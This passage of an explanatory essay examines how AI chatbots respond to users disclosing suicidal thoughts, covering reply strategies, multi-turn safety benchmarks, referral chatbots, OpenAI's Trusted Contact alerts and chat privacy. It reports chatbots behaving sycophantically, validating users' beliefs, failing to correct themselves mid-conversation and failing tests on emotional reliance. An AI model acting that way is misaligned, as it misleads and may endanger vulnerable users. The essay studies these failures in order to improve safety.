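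According to the technology news site The Decoder, Anthropic gives "Always recommend professional help when discussing emotional topics" as an example of a rule that can backfire. A model trained to recommend a therapist every time may learn to treat making the recommendation as the goal, whether or not it helps.

### Four replies to the same message

Suppose a married man in his forties writes to a chatbot late one evening that his family would be better off without him, and that he has never told anyone this. He hasn't mentioned suicide, but he may well be hinting at it.

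The chatbot could give him only a hotline number. This is quick, can't go wrong over many turns, and gives him the most important information if he is about to act. But he has just said that he hasn't told another person, and the reply sends him to one without asking why he hasn't. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, people with suicidal thoughts were less keen than others on being given resources at once. This preference doesn't show which reply would lead more of them to call.

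Pure validation would feel kinder, but it could mislead him. If the chatbot wrote that his feelings make complete sense, that he was brave to share them and that it will always be there for him, he could easily take "make complete sense" as agreement that his family would be better off. Anthropic thinks its newer models handle such conversations better partly because they can acknowledge what users believe without reinforcing it. Here, the chatbot could write that the thought sounds painful and lonely, without saying whether it is true. Validation could also leave him feeling that he has discussed the matter enough, as the sycophantic AI did for some people in the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, and that may make him less likely to talk to his wife.

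Refusing to discuss the subject is the worst of the four, because he has taken the risk of saying it once and the refusal confirms that it can't be talked about. Few developers would choose this now, but the intake study shows that a model can do much the same by accident when working through a list of questions.

In the fourth reply, the model continues the conversation, which would take several messages because a man in distress is unlikely to answer five questions at once.

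**Asking about danger.** The chatbot first acknowledges what he wrote and asks plainly whether he is thinking of killing himself. If he is, it asks whether he has a plan and whether he might act on it tonight. Greist and colleagues' work on computerised suicide questions gives this step reasonable support, although it doesn't show that a chatbot's question prevents suicide.

If he says he might act tonight, the chatbot should immediately give him the crisis number and ask who is in the house and could sit with him. If it can't contact anyone itself, it should tell him so, because users at risk rated honesty about a chatbot's limits as even more important than warmth. If he denies any danger, the chatbot can respond a little less urgently but shouldn't drop the subject, because people often deny suicidal thoughts they have.

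When a man confides suicidal thoughts, a chatbot could ask what makes it hard to tell someone. The support for this is mainly clinical opinion, and it is close to what the psychologist Ursula Whiteside thought was missing from Rottenberg's conversations. The surveys make it plausible, because people's reasons for not telling anyone vary too much for one piece of encouragement to suit them all. If he is afraid of being sent to hospital, he might want help writing a question for his doctor about when that happens. If he is ashamed, the chatbot could tell him that, in one American survey, most people who had had suicidal thoughts had told somebody. If he doesn't want to burden his wife, it could ask whether he would want to know if she were having these thoughts.

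The chatbot should also ask whom he might tell, and not assume it is his wife, because she may be the person he is most afraid of. "Talk to your family" is usually good advice, but it is dangerous in some homes.

Many people know they should tell someone but don't know how to begin. The chatbot could ask him for the facts and help him put them in a message or a line he can say aloud, such as "For a few months I've been thinking you'd all be better off without me, and it's starting to scare me." A useful first sentence includes how serious the thoughts are and how long they have lasted. Without those details, he might have the conversation and still leave his wife unaware of the danger, as Rottenberg did with her parents.

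The evidence for helping someone draft what to say is only suggestive. Young adults have described rehearsing with AI, and Varadarajan and colleagues found a link between a chatbot suggesting that people contact someone close and their doing so. Drafting could work better than suggesting because it goes further. But it could also give the person the relief of having written the words without the trouble of saying them.

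A fair objection to this approach is that it keeps a man at risk talking to software for perhaps 20 minutes, giving the model many chances to get something wrong, while a hotline number takes ten seconds to read. If a model handles long conversations badly, giving only the number might be safer. The case for a longer reply therefore depends on how well models behave over many turns.

### Single messages and whole conversations

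Some of the best-known tests use single questions. Ryan McBain and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation, wrote 30 questions about suicide and put each one to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times, as HealthDay (2025) reports. They compared the answers with clinicians' ratings of how risky each question was. The chatbots did well on the questions with the lowest and highest risk but were inconsistent on those in between, according to ConsumerAffairs' *AI chatbots inconsistent on suicide-related questions, study finds*. Because the study's 9,000 answers came from only 30 questions, they show how consistently each chatbot answers those questions but little about how it would answer others.

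*Assessing Risks of Large Language Models in Mental Health Support* (2026) points out that crisis language often emerges gradually over a conversation. Anthropic has published results for both single messages and longer exchanges. The table gives the percentage of cases in which it judged the model's behaviour appropriate.

| Model | Single message, clear risk | Whole conversation | Taking over a troubled conversation |
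|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2 | 56 | 36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7 | 78 | 73 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6 | 86 | 91 |

The three models score almost the same on single messages but differ by up to 30 points over whole conversations. The single-message scores alone would make Opus 4.1 look nearly as safe as its successor.

Some drop is inevitable, because a longer conversation contains more opportunities to fail. If a model replies appropriately to each message with probability *p*, and its failures are independent, the chance that it gets through *n* messages without one is *pⁿ*. For ten messages,

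$$0.986^{10} \approx 0.87, \qquad 0.972^{10} \approx 0.75.$$

The first figure is close to Opus 4.5's 86 per cent. The second is far above Opus 4.1's 56 per cent, so Opus 4.1 seems to have had a further problem with conversations themselves. This is only an illustration, because Anthropic doesn't give the length of its test conversations and also marks them on other points, such as whether Claude asks clarifying questions and offers resources without being overbearing.

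The last column comes from real conversations about mental health struggles, suicide or self-harm that users had shared with Anthropic. Older versions of Claude had sometimes handled these badly, and the newer model had to continue each conversation from the middle as if the earlier replies were its own. A user who has spent months with a chatbot in an established role is in a similar situation. The improvement from 36 to 91 per cent is large.

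But when Anthropic used the same technique to test whether its models would stop being sycophantic partway through a conversation, Opus 4.5 corrected itself only 10 per cent of the time, compared with 37 per cent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. Anthropic attributes the gap to a trade-off between warmth and pushback, since it had trained Haiku to disagree more and found that this could seem excessive. The test used a broad set of conversations, so the 10 per cent doesn't mean that Opus would agree with the man about his family, but it is a reason to test whether it would.

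OpenAI's figures also improved after it updated GPT-5 in October 2025. The share of replies about suicide that met its standards rose from 77 to 91 per cent, according to The Decoder. OpenAI put reliability in longer, more challenging conversations at over 95 per cent. One can't conclude that ChatGPT was safer than Claude, because each company wrote its own test and definition of a good reply. Nor can one use the remaining 9 per cent to estimate how many suicidal users get a bad answer, because OpenAI warns that error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary traffic.

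The largest improvements were in two areas OpenAI had only just begun to measure. Between the August and October versions of GPT-5, scores rose from 0.507 to 0.976 out of 1 on emotional reliance and from 0.273 to 0.926 on mental health. These tests did not exist when OpenAI released the August version, so it ran them on that version later. For two months, people used a model that failed about half the time on reliance, which OpenAI's standard tests had not been designed to detect. OpenAI has since added emotional reliance to the tests it runs before every release.

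Outside tests are a useful check on figures like these. *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (Axios, May 2026) reported an evaluation by the company Mpathic. Fifty licensed clinicians designed 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long, and Mpathic ran them on six major models. Sonnet 4.5 had the highest combined score for safety and helpfulness. The same model behaved inappropriately in 22 per cent of Anthropic's own test conversations, so a model can rank first and still make many mistakes. The models generally handled explicit suicide risk better than less clear cases, like that of the man who thinks his family would be better off without him. RAND had found the same weakness with single questions.

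All these scores are for 2025 models, and both companies have released newer ones. The scores are better evidence of which kinds of test reveal problems than of how safe today's chatbots are.

How a test supplies the user's messages also affects which replies score well. *DistressBench* (2026), a crisis benchmark, takes them from a fixed set of up to three prompts, and its main scoring method for longer conversations marks only the model's last reply. If the model asks the man whether he is safe tonight, the next scripted message may not contain his answer. The test therefore rewards good questions less than a conversation with a real person would, and it barely penalizes a model that gives a complete speech every time. Because only the last reply is marked, a harmful first reply may also go unpenalized if the model recovers.

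The *VERA-MH Concept Paper* (2025) describes a test that avoids the first problem by having a second language model play the user. Some simulated users are acutely suicidal, some only hint at suicidal thoughts and some are not at risk. A third model grades the conversation on criteria that clinicians developed, marking each as best practice, a missed opportunity, actively damaging or not relevant. The "missed opportunity" category is valuable because it can distinguish a reply that gives only a hotline number from both a good reply and a dangerous one.

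A simulated user still can't show whether the fourth reply works, because it feels no shame when it answers a question about shame and has no real wife to tell. Researchers could get better evidence by asking real users, with their consent and proper crisis care in place, whether they sent the sentence the chatbot helped them write and what the other person understood from it.

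## Referral chatbots and alerts to a trusted person

Someone who drafts a message to his wife with a chatbot's help may never send it. Escalation removes that step by having the system pass the disclosure, or an alert about it, to another person. For example, a referral chatbot in English clinics gives a clinician everything the patient has typed, because the patient is asking for treatment. OpenAI's Trusted Contact sends a friend or relative a short warning, without the conversation, when a user seems to be at serious risk. Researchers have studied the referral chatbot in some depth, but there is almost no public evidence about what Trusted Contact achieves.

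### A chatbot in place of a form

NHS Talking Therapies is England's public service for treating anxiety and depression. Patients can refer themselves without seeing a doctor, and *An AI chatbot for talking therapy referrals* (Sin, 2024) reports that 70 per cent of referrals in 2021 were self-referrals. Many services take them through a web form. Others have added Limbic Access, a chatbot on their websites that asks about patients' details and symptoms in conversation and includes some sympathetic phrases. The chatbot adds the answers to the patient's health record, where the clinician can read them before the first appointment.

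In a 2024 *Nature Medicine* study, Johanna Habicht and colleagues tested whether the chatbot brought in more patients. The Mental Elf's *Are chatbots the answer to minimising inequalities in treatment access?* explains that they compared 14 services that introduced it with 14 that did not, counting referrals in the three months before the launch and the three months after. The comparison services all had an online form, and the researchers matched them to the chatbot services on number of referrals, recovery rates and waiting times. The data covered about 129,400 patients.

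Referrals rose from 30,690 to 36,070 in the services with the chatbot and from 30,425 to 32,240 in the others. The published increases are 15 and 6 per cent, but the first should be 17.5 per cent. One gets 15 by dividing the rise by the later total instead of the earlier one. If the chatbot services had grown only as fast as the comparison services, they would have had about 32,520 referrals, so the number of extra referrals is

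$$36{,}070 - 30{,}690\times\frac{32{,}240}{30{,}425} \approx 3{,}550,$$

or about 250 for each service over three months.

Growth was much larger in some minority groups. The odds ratios in the table compare growth in the two sets of services, and a value of 1 would mean that both grew equally. The ratios come from *Digital front door technologies to pre-assess people before assessment* (Fleeman, Mahon and colleagues, 2026), an independent assessment for Britain's National Institute for Health and Care Research.

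| Patients | With chatbot | Without | Odds ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | +17.5% | +6% | 1.10 (1.08–1.13) |
| Asian | +39% | +8% | 1.29 (1.16–1.42) |
| Black | +40% | +4% | 1.35 (1.18–1.55) |
| Non-binary | +179% | −5% | 2.95 (2.07–4.21) |

The wide interval for non-binary people suggests there were few of them. Part of their increase could also come from record-keeping, if the chatbot made it easier than the old form to report a non-binary gender.

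The main weakness is that nobody assigned the chatbot at random. A service that buys one may also redesign its website or start advertising, and NICE's *Assessment report overview of digital front door technologies to pre-assess people* (2025) notes that the researchers could not adjust for such changes. (NICE is the body that advises the NHS on which treatments and technologies to use.) For example, a campaign aimed at Black and Asian communities would produce much the same pattern as in the table. The narrow interval for all patients doesn't rule out these other explanations. It is nearly as narrow as if every referral were an independent event, so it can include little allowance for one service's referrals rising that spring for reasons unrelated to the chatbot.

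The researchers also had a commercial interest. In *Closing the accessibility gap to mental health treatment with AI*, a summary for other scientists, they call themselves "our team at Limbic", the company that makes the chatbot. Limbic charges the NHS between £4.20 and £6.59 for each referral, according to NICE's *Digital front door technologies to gather service user information* (2025), so the study's main outcome is also what the company sells. NICE's committee thought this did not invalidate the findings but made independent research more important. However, the referral numbers come from a public NHS dataset that anyone can check.

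### Why more people came forward

At the end of the referral, patients could leave a comment, and 42,332 did. Software sorted the comments into nine themes. The positive themes were that the chatbot was convenient, gave people hope, made them realise they needed treatment, and was "human-free". People from gender minorities mentioned the absence of a human more often than men and women did. Asian and Black patients were more likely than white patients to mention realising they needed help.

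The absence of a human can't by itself explain why the chatbot did better than the web form in the comparison services because, as Sin points out, the form didn't involve a human either. *LGBTQ+ experiences of accessing NHS adult mental health services during COVID-19*, an interview study in North West England, offers some support for the idea that minority patients came forward because a machine would not judge them. Bisexual and gender-minority patients in the study preferred self-referral because it was anonymous and spared them judgment, but they were talking about self-referral in general.

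Sin suggests instead that the chatbot seemed to be "alongside" patients as they worked through a long list of questions, some of them painful, and that many would otherwise have given up. The explanation would then be rapport, or simply good design. Habicht and colleagues tried to separate the two in a randomised comparison of their chatbot, a standard web form and an interactive chatbot without AI. People rated the AI version the best to use. However, they were only imagining that they needed treatment, and the experiment did not measure whether they would have finished a real referral.

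The comments are weak evidence for any explanation. They averaged only 51 characters, or about ten words, and they came from people who had reached the end, so they leave out patients who quit because they disliked talking to software.

Patients who use Limbic Access know that a clinician will read their answers. Thousands of them told the chatbot about their symptoms so that a professional would find out, even though the experiments on virtual interviewers suggested that people are more candid when they think nobody is listening. Escalation need not put people off if they have asked for it and know who will read what they write. The study counted referrals, so it can't show whether patients were more honest than they would have been on a form. Fleeman and colleagues found no relevant information on the quality or accuracy of what such chatbots collect.

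### From referral to treatment

A referral only helps if treatment follows. Waiting times did not change significantly, and the chatbot did not seem to reduce the number of clinical assessments, but Sin worries that more referrals could just move the bottleneck to a later stage of care. Nationally, 1.8 million people were referred in 2023, 1.2 million attended a first session, for assessment, and fewer than 700,000 attended a second, their first with their own therapist, according to *Short-Form Psychoeducation Videos*. If the 3,550 extra patients were typical, about 2,370 would have had an assessment and fewer than 1,400 would have seen a therapist after that.

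Limbic told NICE's assessors that patients who used its referral chatbot were more likely than others to attend assessments and treatment. Those figures are unpublished, and people who complete a chatbot's questions may have been more determined than other patients to begin with.

An earlier study of the same chatbot, *Using Conversational AI to Facilitate Mental Health Assessments and Improve Clinical Efficiency*, covered 64,862 patients at nine services and found that clinical assessments were 12.7 minutes shorter after a chatbot referral. Here too, some of the authors had developed and commercialised the product. NICE's clinical experts said services would spend any time saved on better conversations with patients. This could matter for disclosure, since a clinician who already has the questionnaire scores has more time to ask about the reasons for them, but nobody has measured whether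 this happens.

In July 2025, NICE allowed the NHS to use Limbic Access and Wysa's Digital Referral Assistant for three years while the companies collect more evidence. About 40 per cent of Talking Therapies services were already using Limbic. Fleeman and colleagues found no reports of harm, but they found only two peer-reviewed studies, both of Limbic. Most of the data concerned an older version of it. NICE wants services to keep their other referral routes open. It heard that people facing domestic violence or insecure housing may avoid digital services because they doubt they are confidential, and that a chatbot may misunderstand people whose first language isn't English.

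Little of this evidence concerns people in immediate danger. According to Veeva's *Evaluation of a conversational information collection tool to access talk therapy*, a larger study with a similar description, and with Habicht as its contact, has 104,874 participants but excludes anyone in crisis. A clinic's referral chatbot is also for people who have already decided to look for help, whereas someone who tells ChatGPT about suicidal thoughts may have decided not to.

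### How Trusted Contact works

OpenAI began to offer Trusted Contact to adults in May 2026. It extended an existing system that alerts parents when a teenager's linked account shows signs of acute distress. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) describes the adult version, and OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT* gives more detail.

1. An adult user with a personal account chooses one other adult, such as a friend or relative, in the settings. Business and university workspaces do not have the feature.
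2. That person receives an invitation explaining the role and has a week to accept. Nothing is active until they do.
3. Software monitors the user's conversations for talk of suicide that suggests a serious safety concern.
4. If it finds any, the user sees a notice that OpenAI may alert the contact, along with suggestions for how to start the conversation themselves.
5. A small team of trained reviewers looks at the conversation. OpenAI aims to finish this within an hour.
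6. If the reviewers agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message by email, text, WhatsApp or in the app. It says that suicide came up in a concerning way and asks them to check in. It contains no transcript or details of the chat.

The fourth step is the most thoughtful part of the design. OpenAI says that if users see no notice, no reviewer will read the conversation and nobody will alert the contact, so users don't have to wonder after every dark remark whether their contact has been told. The notice also gives them a chance to tell the contact first, in their own words, which is the rehearsal that clinicians thought was missing from Sophie Rottenberg's conversations. But someone determined to keep a secret gets the same warning, and may take back what they wrote or tell the contact it was a misunderstanding.

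The short message is a similar compromise. Users might never sign up if a parent could read their chats, but the contact can't tell from the message whether the user has a plan for tonight or has had the same thoughts for years. An alert might have made Rottenberg's parents doubt her reassurances, because it is sent after a reviewer judges that the danger may be serious, but they would not have learned about her plan from it.

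Much therefore depends on what the contact does next. OpenAI's *Being someone's trusted contact* gives sensible advice, such as asking plainly about suicide and whether the person might act on the thoughts soon, and not saying how much their death would hurt everyone else. That last point matters for people who keep quiet to protect their families. One suggested opening, "You have not seemed like yourself lately," seems worse. The user already knows that an alert may have gone out, and could well see through this. Somebody who has just learned that software flagged their private thoughts will probably want to be told the real reason for the call.

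### Who will sign up

Holly Wilcox, a suicide prevention researcher at Johns Hopkins, told NPR that the feature is "a small step in the right direction." Her first objection is that it is optional and easy to avoid. A user can open another account with no trusted contact.

This is a limitation, but a compulsory version would also be easy to avoid, and people would have much more reason to avoid it. The better argument for an optional feature is that people can sign up while they are well. Rottenberg was hiding her thoughts that winter and would probably not have named a contact. She might have named her best friend the previous summer, when she was travelling and had no reason to think she would need it. This only works if healthy people bother to set it up. OpenAI told NPR that it had seen "good adoption" but did not share how many people had signed up or how often it sent alerts.

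Wilcox also worries about invitations that aren't accepted, because a user who finally asks somebody for support and gets no answer may feel worse than before. OpenAI has tried to soften this by limiting what the user learns. According to its *Declining or removing yourself as a trusted contact*, the user learns only that the person is unable to take on the role at this time, which could mean that they missed the deadline. OpenAI also recommends talking to the person first, but a user who has done so will find it harder to believe that the person missed the email. After an outright refusal, the user can never invite that person again, so a contact who later reconsiders can't accept the role in the app.

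Trusted Contact does not help people who have nobody they trust. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, lacking such a person was a common reason for turning to AI.

Wilcox would prefer companies to work with crisis services such as the 988 line, so that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what was going on. This would help people without a trusted friend, and the trained person would know how to assess the danger. But it would put a stranger into what felt like a private chat. In the same survey, the people most at risk were also the least keen on escalation. Asking the user first ("Would you like to talk to a counsellor here, now?") would avoid most of the intrusion and still save them from having to make a call.

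### Other developers and the law

Most alternatives do not escalate the case to another person. When software detects a risk of suicide or self-harm in a conversation with Claude, Anthropic shows the user a banner with ways to reach a helpline or a trained person, but the user still has to make contact. Wysa's referral assistant, by contrast, flags patients for a healthcare professional to review and offers them mindfulness exercises in the meantime. It can do this because, unlike a general chatbot, it is connected to a clinic that has a duty to the patient. NHS staff contact patients whose referrals raise concerns about risk.

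American law does not require companies to build one. New York's law on AI companions, in force since November 2025, requires operators to have a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts or self-harm and referring the user to crisis services. Operators must also remind users that they are not talking to a human, at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours after that. California's Senate Bill 243, in force since January 2026, requires operators to have and publish a protocol that includes referring suicidal users to a crisis service. It adds rules for users the operator knows are minors, such as a reminder every three hours to take a break, and lets people harmed by a violation sue.

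On this point, a company complies with either law, as enacted, if its chatbot shows the right phone number. Neither law requires the company to tell another person. That is probably wise while nobody knows whether alerts do more good than harm. But ChatGPT gave Rottenberg the number for 988, so a chatbot could have complied with this part of either law in every suicidal conversation she had.

From July 2027, California will also require operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. The count will be of limited use without data on how many of those users were in danger and how many other users in danger the software missed.

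### How often an alert would be right

Because so few users are at risk, false alarms could easily outnumber correct alerts. The following illustration uses OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent of weekly users, and the other figures are invented. Suppose that the detector flags 90 per cent of users at risk (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 99 per cent of everyone else (its specificity). The share of flagged users who are really at risk is then

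$$\frac{0.0015\times0.90}{0.0015\times0.90+0.9985\times0.01}\approx 0.12.$$

Among 100,000 users, the software would flag 135 of the 150 who are at risk and about 1,000 who are not, so about seven out of eight alerts would be wrong. If OpenAI sent the alerts straight to users' mothers, it would frighten many whose children were writing a crime novel or grieving for a friend.

Human review is meant to prevent this. If reviewers passed on 90 per cent of the real cases and 5 per cent of the false ones, contacts would receive about 122 correct alerts and 50 mistaken ones, so 71 per cent would be correct. But reviewers would also dismiss 13 or 14 people in danger, in addition to the 15 whom the software had missed.

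Letting people opt in could also make alerts more accurate, if those who sign up are more likely to need them. If suicidal planning were ten times as common among them (1.5 per cent), 58 per cent of the software's alerts would be correct, even without human review. A detector that is nearly useless when applied to everyone can therefore be quite useful for a high-risk group.

Wilcox's proposal looks much harder to carry out on the same assumptions. With 900 million weekly users, the detector would flag about 10 million people a week. If a trained person spent only five minutes with each, this would take more than 21,000 full-time staff, and crisis lines are unlikely to have that many to spare. Raising the detector's specificity from 99 to 99.9 per cent would cut the number of people flagged to about 2.1 million a week and make more than half of the alerts correct.

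Replacing these figures would take only ordinary data. Clinicians would have to judge a random sample of conversations without knowing which ones the software had flagged. The sample would have to include many unflagged conversations, because reviewing only flagged ones can't show what the detector misses. The clinicians would also have to agree on what counts as a serious concern. They would still be judging only what people wrote, and only following up with the users could show how much danger they were in.

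### When alerts could reach fewer people

Even accurate alerts could backfire if they made people stop confiding in the chatbot. Let *D* be the share of people at risk who tell the chatbot, and *R* the share of those disclosures that reach another person. The share of people at risk whom another person learns about through the chatbot is then *D* × *R*.

As a second illustration, with all the numbers invented, suppose that 60 per cent of people at risk tell the chatbot and that 10 per cent of those disclosures reach a person without any alerts, because the user goes on to tell someone. That makes 6 per cent of people at risk. If alerts double *R* to 20 per cent, they will help overall as long as

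$$D \times 0.20 > 0.60 \times 0.10, \qquad \text{so} \qquad D > 0.30.$$

Disclosure would have to fall by half, from 60 to 30 per cent, before a system with alerts reached fewer people than one without. That margin depends on the alerts doubling *R*. If few people signed up and *R* rose only from 10 to 12 per cent, a fall in disclosure from 60 to 50 per cent would cancel the benefit. A small, well-publicised scheme could easily have this problem, because people who never signed up might still believe that ChatGPT reports on its users. They may already be wary for other reasons, such as the chance that police or a court will obtain their chats.

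The calculation also assumes that confiding in a chatbot does no good or harm unless another person hears about it. Suppose instead that each disclosure has a value *b* of its own, on a scale where reaching a person is worth 1. Alerts then break even when disclosure falls to

$$D_{\text{new}} = 0.60\times\frac{0.10+b}{0.20+b}.$$

If the chatbot's replies help people stay safe and *b* is 0.1, the break-even point rises to 40 per cent, so alerts are worthwhile only if they put off fewer people. If confiding in the chatbot mainly displaces conversations with others and *b* is −0.05, the break-even point falls to 20 per cent. Someone who agrees with Rottenberg's mother about displacement should be less worried about alerts driving people away from chatbots, since some of those people might talk to a friend instead.

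Averages could also hide the worst outcome, in which the people in greatest danger stop confiding because they have the most to fear from intervention, while the additional alerts concern people who would soon have told somebody anyway. Researchers should therefore measure *D* and *R* separately for people at higher and lower risk.

OpenAI could find out much of this by prompting a random half of its adult users to set up Trusted Contact and comparing everyone in that half, including those who declined, with the other half. Its software could count explicit disclosures in both groups, but a fall could mean either that people felt better or that they had learned to avoid certain words. Researchers would also need confidential surveys on whether people had suicidal thoughts, whether they told the chatbot, and whether anyone else found out. If a contact received an alert, researchers should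 also ask what the contact did, because a disclosure would count as having reached a person whether a sister drove over that evening or sent a thumbs-up the next day.

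## Who can read what people tell a chatbot

When OpenAI alerts a user's chosen contact that something is wrong, it doesn't share the conversation. But other people could see the conversation, including company staff, outside contractors, lawyers, the police and anyone who opens the user's laptop. A chat feels private because only a machine replies, an illusion of privacy that Weisband and Kiesler warned about in 1996. Most chats probably go unread, but users can't tell which ones are read and have limited control over who reads theirs.

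### What the companies' rules allow

The table covers personal accounts in late 2026. The rules come from OpenAI's help page on consumer data, Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026) and several Anthropic pages, including *Updates to our Privacy Policy*.

| | ChatGPT | Gemini | Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Why staff or contractors may read chats | Abuse, user support, legal matters, improving models | Improving services, safety, feedback | Enforcing usage rules, feedback, training |
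| Use in training | Unless the user opts out | Unless the user turns off "Keep activity" | Unless the user opts out |
| Advertising | Chats can influence which ads some users see | Chats not used for ads | No ads |
| How long chats last | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions | 18 months by default, but up to three years if a person reviewed them | Five years if the user allows training |
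| Temporary or incognito chats | Kept for up to 30 days | Kept for 72 hours | Not used to improve Claude |

Company staff can read chats even when users have opted out of training. OpenAI's staff can read them to investigate abuse, and Google's reviewers can read even temporary chats for safety. Anthropic may also train on chats flagged for safety review despite an opt-out, according to the policy that took effect in July 2026, as reproduced by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks changes to companies' terms. Safety software looks for talk of suicide or violence, so reviewers are especially likely to read the disclosures people would least want a stranger to see.

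Users who read only one help page could easily misjudge who can see their chats. One Anthropic page lists only two situations in which employees can see a conversation: when the user agrees to share it as feedback, and when staff need to enforce the usage rules. But according to another, *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, a small number of staff who work on training also have access to chats that users have allowed the company to use, after Anthropic separates those chats from the user's ID.

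Google similarly disconnects chats from accounts before sending them to contractors. This helps, but a woman who mentions her village, her employer and her son's rare illness has identified herself without giving her name. Deleting a chat does not remove a copy that a reviewer has seen. If somebody has turned off "Keep activity" and then sends feedback, even by rating a reply, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of their chats and may keep them for three years.

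Advertisers cannot read ChatGPT conversations, but OpenAI uses them to choose ads. Under OpenAI's *Europe privacy policy* (2026), people on the Free and Go plans who agree to personalised ads see ads based partly on their past chats. Those who choose generic ads still see ads based on their current chat. Advertisers receive only totals, such as the number of clicks. According to ConductAtlas, OpenAI revised its US policy in September 2026 to state explicitly that it collects Free and Go users' ad history and interests. An ad based on past chats could hint at their subject to anyone looking at the screen.

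For many users, the most likely reader is someone they know. An employer that administers a business account may be able to see what employees type into it, according to OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026). Anyone who can unlock a user's phone or laptop can usually read the chat history, which is how Sophie Rottenberg's best friend found her conversations. Temporary chats never appear in the history, so they protect better against this kind of reader than against the company that runs the chatbot.

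### Why the law treats a chatbot differently from a therapist

In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told the podcaster Theo Von that people discuss their most personal matters with ChatGPT, and that young people especially use it as a therapist. He said the law protects these conversations when they are with a therapist, doctor or lawyer but not with ChatGPT, so a court could make OpenAI hand them over in a lawsuit. He thought conversations with AI should have similar protection.

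The protection he meant is called privilege, a right to keep certain confidential communications out of court. American law grants it to particular relationships because people will not get proper help if they are afraid to speak. The Supreme Court gave this reason in *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), when it recognised a privilege for psychotherapy in federal courts. A chatbot user may need to speak just as freely, but a chatbot has no licence, no patients in the legal sense and no professional body that can discipline it. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, binds healthcare providers, insurers and their contractors, but not makers of general chatbots.

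Altman also had a business reason to want a privilege, because OpenAI was resisting demands for its users' chats. The New York Times was suing the company for copyright infringement and wanted evidence of how ChatGPT used its articles. In May 2025, a magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had deleted. Most business and university customers were exempt. OpenAI's duty to save new chats ended that September, and the judge formally lifted the order in October, but the company still had to keep some of the chats it had already saved. The judge later ordered it to give the publishers 20 million chats with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld that decision in January 2026.

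Few of the people who wrote those chats had anything to do with the lawsuit. The order showed that a court can stop a company from deleting conversations it has promised to delete, though it did not make these ones public.

Two federal rulings in February 2026 dealt with privilege directly. In *United States v. Heppner*, a financial executive charged with fraud had used Claude to work on his defence. Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use the documents this produced, because Claude is not a lawyer, Heppner's lawyers had not told him to use it, and Anthropic's privacy policy gave him little reason to expect confidentiality. In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a magistrate judge in Michigan refused to make a plaintiff who was representing herself hand over material from her use of ChatGPT. He treated the material as work product, meaning material prepared for a lawsuit, and found that she had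 not revealed it to another person by using ChatGPT, which he considered a tool.

The rulings disagree about how much it matters that a company receives the text, but the cases also differed. Warner represented herself, while Heppner had lawyers but worked without their direction. Neither decision would much help a father who tells a chatbot about his drinking and later faces a custody dispute, because he was not preparing for a lawsuit when he wrote it.

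A legal privilege for chatbot conversations could keep the father's messages out of court, but the company's staff could still review them unless the law restricted that too.

### When companies go to the police

Police can demand chats from AI companies, and the companies can also hand them over voluntarily. OpenAI (2026) requires valid legal process before it meets a demand, unless it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious physical injury. Anthropic makes a similar exception for emergencies, and police can ask it to preserve an account's data while they obtain the legal papers.

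Companies have more discretion when they volunteer information. In August 2025, OpenAI said that it sends conversations about harming others to human reviewers, who may tell the police if they find an imminent threat of serious physical harm. At the time, it was not referring self-harm cases to the police, to protect users' privacy. Anthropic's July 2026 policy allows the company to disclose information when it believes in good faith that doing so is reasonably necessary to prevent serious harm to a person or property, address illegal activity or enforce its terms.

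*Anthropic's new privacy policy*, an unsourced post on the forum LessWrong, argues that this clause replaces a warrant with the company's good faith. The side-by-side text from ConductAtlas only partly supports the complaint. The January version already let Anthropic disclose data to protect anyone's health and safety, and to answer authorities' requests or assist their investigations. The new version names law enforcement and adds harm to property as a reason for disclosure, but it also requires disclosure to be reasonably necessary. The post has a stronger case when it objects that the company itself decides what is necessary, and that "illegal activity" can cover protest or abortion where governments have banned them.

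The best-known dispute is about a company's decision not to call the police. In February 2026, an attacker killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a school. OpenAI had flagged and closed the attacker's ChatGPT account the previous June over conversations about gun violence. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had wanted to alert the Canadian police. OpenAI decided against it because it saw no credible and imminent plan. Families sued for negligence, according to *Anthropic's new privacy policy* (2026).

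OpenAI later told the Canadian government that it would have reported the account under its revised criteria. The company thus conceded that the old threshold was too high for this case, but not that a report would have prevented the attack eight months later. A lower threshold would also lead to reports on more novelists, gamers and people frightened by their own violent thoughts. Judging the trade-off would require knowing how many accounts OpenAI closes for similar reasons and how many of their owners go on to hurt someone.

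Therapists face a similar problem. Since the California case of *Tarasoff* in the 1970s, many American states have required or allowed them to break confidentiality when a patient threatens somebody. But a therapist knows the patient's history, can ask what the patient meant and can arrange another appointment. A reviewer at a technology company has only a transcript, and closing the account ends the only conversation in which the person was talking about the threat.

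### Helping people see what they have revealed

Researchers have tried to help users notice the risk and do something about it. Li, Xiao and Li (2026), in *Disclose with Care*, had a chatbot interview 188 American adults about using AI in job interviews, a mildly sensitive subject because some had hidden it from employers. They randomly assigned people to three groups:

- 66 people submitted the conversation as it was;
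- 62 could edit the transcript freely before submitting it;
- 60 could edit it with help from a language model, which underlined identifying details and offered to replace them with a label such as "[NAME1]" or with something vaguer.

The AI-aided group removed 41.2 per cent of its identifying details. The group that edited freely, without AI help, increased its identifying details by 2.6 per cent, because people corrected typing errors and added to their answers. Editing freely still reassured people, who felt about as in control of their privacy (3.92 out of 5) as the AI-aided group did (4.08).

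The final transcripts contained an average of 0.107 identifying details per message in the AI-aided group and 0.247 in the group that could not edit. Editing may explain only part of that gap. If the averages and the percentage were calculated in the same way, the AI-aided group must have started with about

$$\frac{0.107}{1-0.412} \approx 0.18$$

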